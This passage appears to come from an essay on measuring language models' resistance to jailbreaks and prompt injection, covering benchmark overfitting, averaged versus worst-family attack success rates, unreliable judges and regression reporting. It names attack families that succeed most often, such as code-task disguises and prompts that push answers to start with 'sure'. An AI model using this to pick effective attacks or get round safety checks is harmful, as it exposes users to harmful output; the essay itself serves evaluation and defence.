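Astra improves on Sol much less on these attacks, with a failure rate about one-third of Sol's on Gray Swan's tests, compared with one-eighteenth on OpenAI's. The different ways of counting do not explain this gap. Under the formula above, Gray Swan's results correspond to failure rates per attempt of about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, still only a 3.5-fold difference. OpenAI's tests use its GPT-Red evaluations, and Astra trained against GPT-Red, so some of its gain may be specific to that attacker. Gray Swan's scenarios may also be harder in ways that affect Astra more.

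The results for Astra, the strongest model, also do not apply to GPT-6 Luna, the model that most people use for free. Luna resisted 95.80% of indirect injections, according to 鲍's Chinese news article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. If the tests were the same, Luna's failure rate was 20 times Astra's.

### Newer models and new harmful requests

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues investigated this in their 2026 survey, which included experiments with 13 jailbreak methods on ten models. They used HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors, then wrote a new set of harmful goals that overlapped little with those behaviors. They also fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench to see how much this would improve their scores. The newer models in this comparison were OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,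 which are also far from current.

| Average attack success rate (%) | HarmBench | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| The same models fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| Two newer models | 19.8 | 22.8 |

The newer models' advantage was 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new goals, which they were unlikely to have seen, so exposure to HarmBench's goals probably does not explain all of it. Fine-tuning on HarmBench alone lowered the older models' rate by 27.9 points, however, so exposure can still help a great deal.

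These numbers need some caution because the comparison uses two of the most robust newer models. Across all nine models tested on the new goals, the newer ones averaged 42.5% and the older ones 48.4%, a difference of about 6 points. For the four models in the table above, the nine-model results give a gap of 31.6 points instead of 36.0. All 13 results for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are also identical to those for the fine-tuned Qwen on the new goals, so one set is probably a copying error.

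Newer models were not always safer. Xu and colleagues report success rates as high as 63% against DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, two open models. The 63% figure appears to be an average over attacks, because one attack, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded 99% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 95% against Qwen3-235B.

One model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, does seem to have learned the HarmBench benchmark. The LLM-Adaptive attack never succeeded against it on HarmBench but succeeded on 74% of the new goals. The success rate of ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a harmless task such as writing code, rose from 0% to 66%. The average success rate over all attacks on the model rose much less, from 35.1% to 43.2%.

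New goals also do not test a model against new attack families. Xu and colleagues used the same 13 attack methods for both sets of goals, and most of those methods date from 2023 or 2024. A developer could have trained a model on those methods with other harmful requests. That model would do well on both sets but remain weak against a method it had never seen.

### Averages and the weakest family

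Suppose a model faces four attack families, which succeed 2%, 3%, 5% and 70% of the time. The average is

$$\frac{2+3+5+70}{4} = 20\%$$

Two models can have the same average failure rate across attack families but differ in how well they resist the most effective attack. If a model fails 20% of the time against every family, an attacker who knows the best method still succeeds only 20% of the time. Against a model that also averages 20% but is much weaker against one family, that attacker might succeed 70% of the time. Only this uneven failure rate matches the pattern expected from attack-family overfitting.

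The average also depends on how many attacks the tester includes from each family. Adding three more suffix attacks that each succeed 2% of the time would lower the first model's average to 12.3% without making the model safer. HarmBench's seven suffix attacks improved R2D2's ranking in this way.

Real results can closely resemble the invented example. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports an average attack success rate of 20.0% against Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. The rate was zero for plain requests and for commands to ignore the safety rules, 6% for role-play, 32% for hypothetical scenarios, and 62% for requests in a code or another unusual form. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, attacks on o1-mini using HarmBench succeeded 16.8% of the time on average, but the ReNeLLM attack succeeded 68.5% of the time.

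Some studies instead report the share of harmful goals for which at least one attack works. For the invented model, this share is at least 70%, because one family alone reaches that level. It would be exactly 70% if the other families worked only on goals that the strongest family also achieved, about 73% if the families succeeded independently, and 80% if no two families worked on the same goal. This measure can show a serious weakness even when the average is low, but it doesn't identify which family is responsible.

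A score that counts a question as broken if at least one attack succeeds rises as testers add attacks or repeat them. Xu and colleagues generated ten jailbreaks with each method for each of 12 questions, and ReNeLLM's outcome often changed between attempts on the same question. If a method works 30% of the time on one question, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Two such scores are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

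### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking of models. *Systematic Evaluation* scored seven models with two judges. The first, Phi-4 itself, counted an attack as successful if it judged the answer harmful or partly harmful. The second counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases or had fewer than 50 characters, and counted every other answer as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent over 250 prompts per model.

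| Model | Phi-4 as judge | Phi-4, fully harmful answers only | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama 3.1 was the most vulnerable model when scored by the rules but the second safest when scored by Phi-4. Most of the difference arose because the rules' list of refusal phrases had only straight apostrophes, so they missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals of this kind, and no longer counting them as failures lowers its failure rate to 21.2%.

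Phi-4's verdicts are not a reliable standard either. The researchers decided to count partly harmful answers after seeing the results, which raised the overall rate from 2.6% to 29.1%. They had not validated Phi-4's verdicts against human labels, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 also graded its own answers.

Xu and colleagues compared model judges with human labels on 300 examples. A model that simply labeled answers safe or unsafe produced an attack success rate 11.66 percentage points away from the human one. LlamaGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, was off by 8.33 points, and a group of models that voted was off by only 0.34, or one answer in 300. The group used about 18 times as many tokens as LlamaGuard.

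Judge errors can create or hide differences between attack families. Xu and colleagues found that the judges often relied on words such as "sure" and misjudged harmful content in fiction. LLM-Adaptive pushes models to begin their responses with such words, so a judge with these biases could exaggerate the attack's success while misjudging role-play attacks. A developer might then mistake the judge's bias for a difference in the model's resistance to the two kinds of attack.

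The problem gets worse as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the judge's false alarms may not. If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the measured failure rate is about 3%, and two-thirds of the reported failures are false alarms. Astra's failure rate on indirect injections is 0.21%, and a judge that wrongly flagged one in 500 safe outcomes could account for nearly all of those failures.

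Scores also depend on how much of an answer the judge is given. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens a model could generate changed attack success rates by up to 30%. A short limit can cut off an answer after its warnings but before its harmful content. In *Systematic Evaluation*, the judge, Phi-4, was given only the first 500 characters of each answer, perhaps 80 words, so it could have missed harmful content later in the answer.

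### Reporting breadth and retention

To show that a model resists unfamiliar attacks, a developer would have to name the attack families used in training and report results separately for each held-out family. The developer would also have to rerun each attack method against every release, with the same budget, to show that resistance lasts from one release to the next. This invented example gives attack success rates, in percent, for two releases of a model without filters.

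| Attack family | Used in training | Earlier release, fresh attacks | New release, fresh attacks | New release, old attacks replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | Both releases | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Rewrites | Earlier release | 5 | 25 | 2 |
| Code tasks | New release | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Human conversations | Neither | 70 | 66 | 30 |

The average success rate of fresh attacks falls from about 35% to 25%, but the new release is much weaker than the previous one against rewrites. Replaying old rewrites would not reveal this weakness. Neither release has much protection against attacks made through human conversations.

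OpenAI's cards contain parts of such a report. For Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and did new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers. The regression tests use known jailbreaks, so they could miss a loss like the one in the rewrites row.

Developers also tend to drop tests that their models pass, which makes forgetting harder to find. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed examples from the StrongREJECT jailbreak test that all its models had consistently handled safely. It has also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. Such tests can still show whether a later model has lost a defense. GPT-5.2's faster version did worse than its predecessor even on the filtered jailbreak test. OpenAI traced some of the failures to the grader and said the rest appeared to be a real regression on requests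 about illicit activity.

A full report would also include human labels for a sample of answers from each attack family, to check whether the judge scores all the families by the same standard. It would include refusal rates on harmless requests written in the same styles as the attacks, to detect over-refusal.
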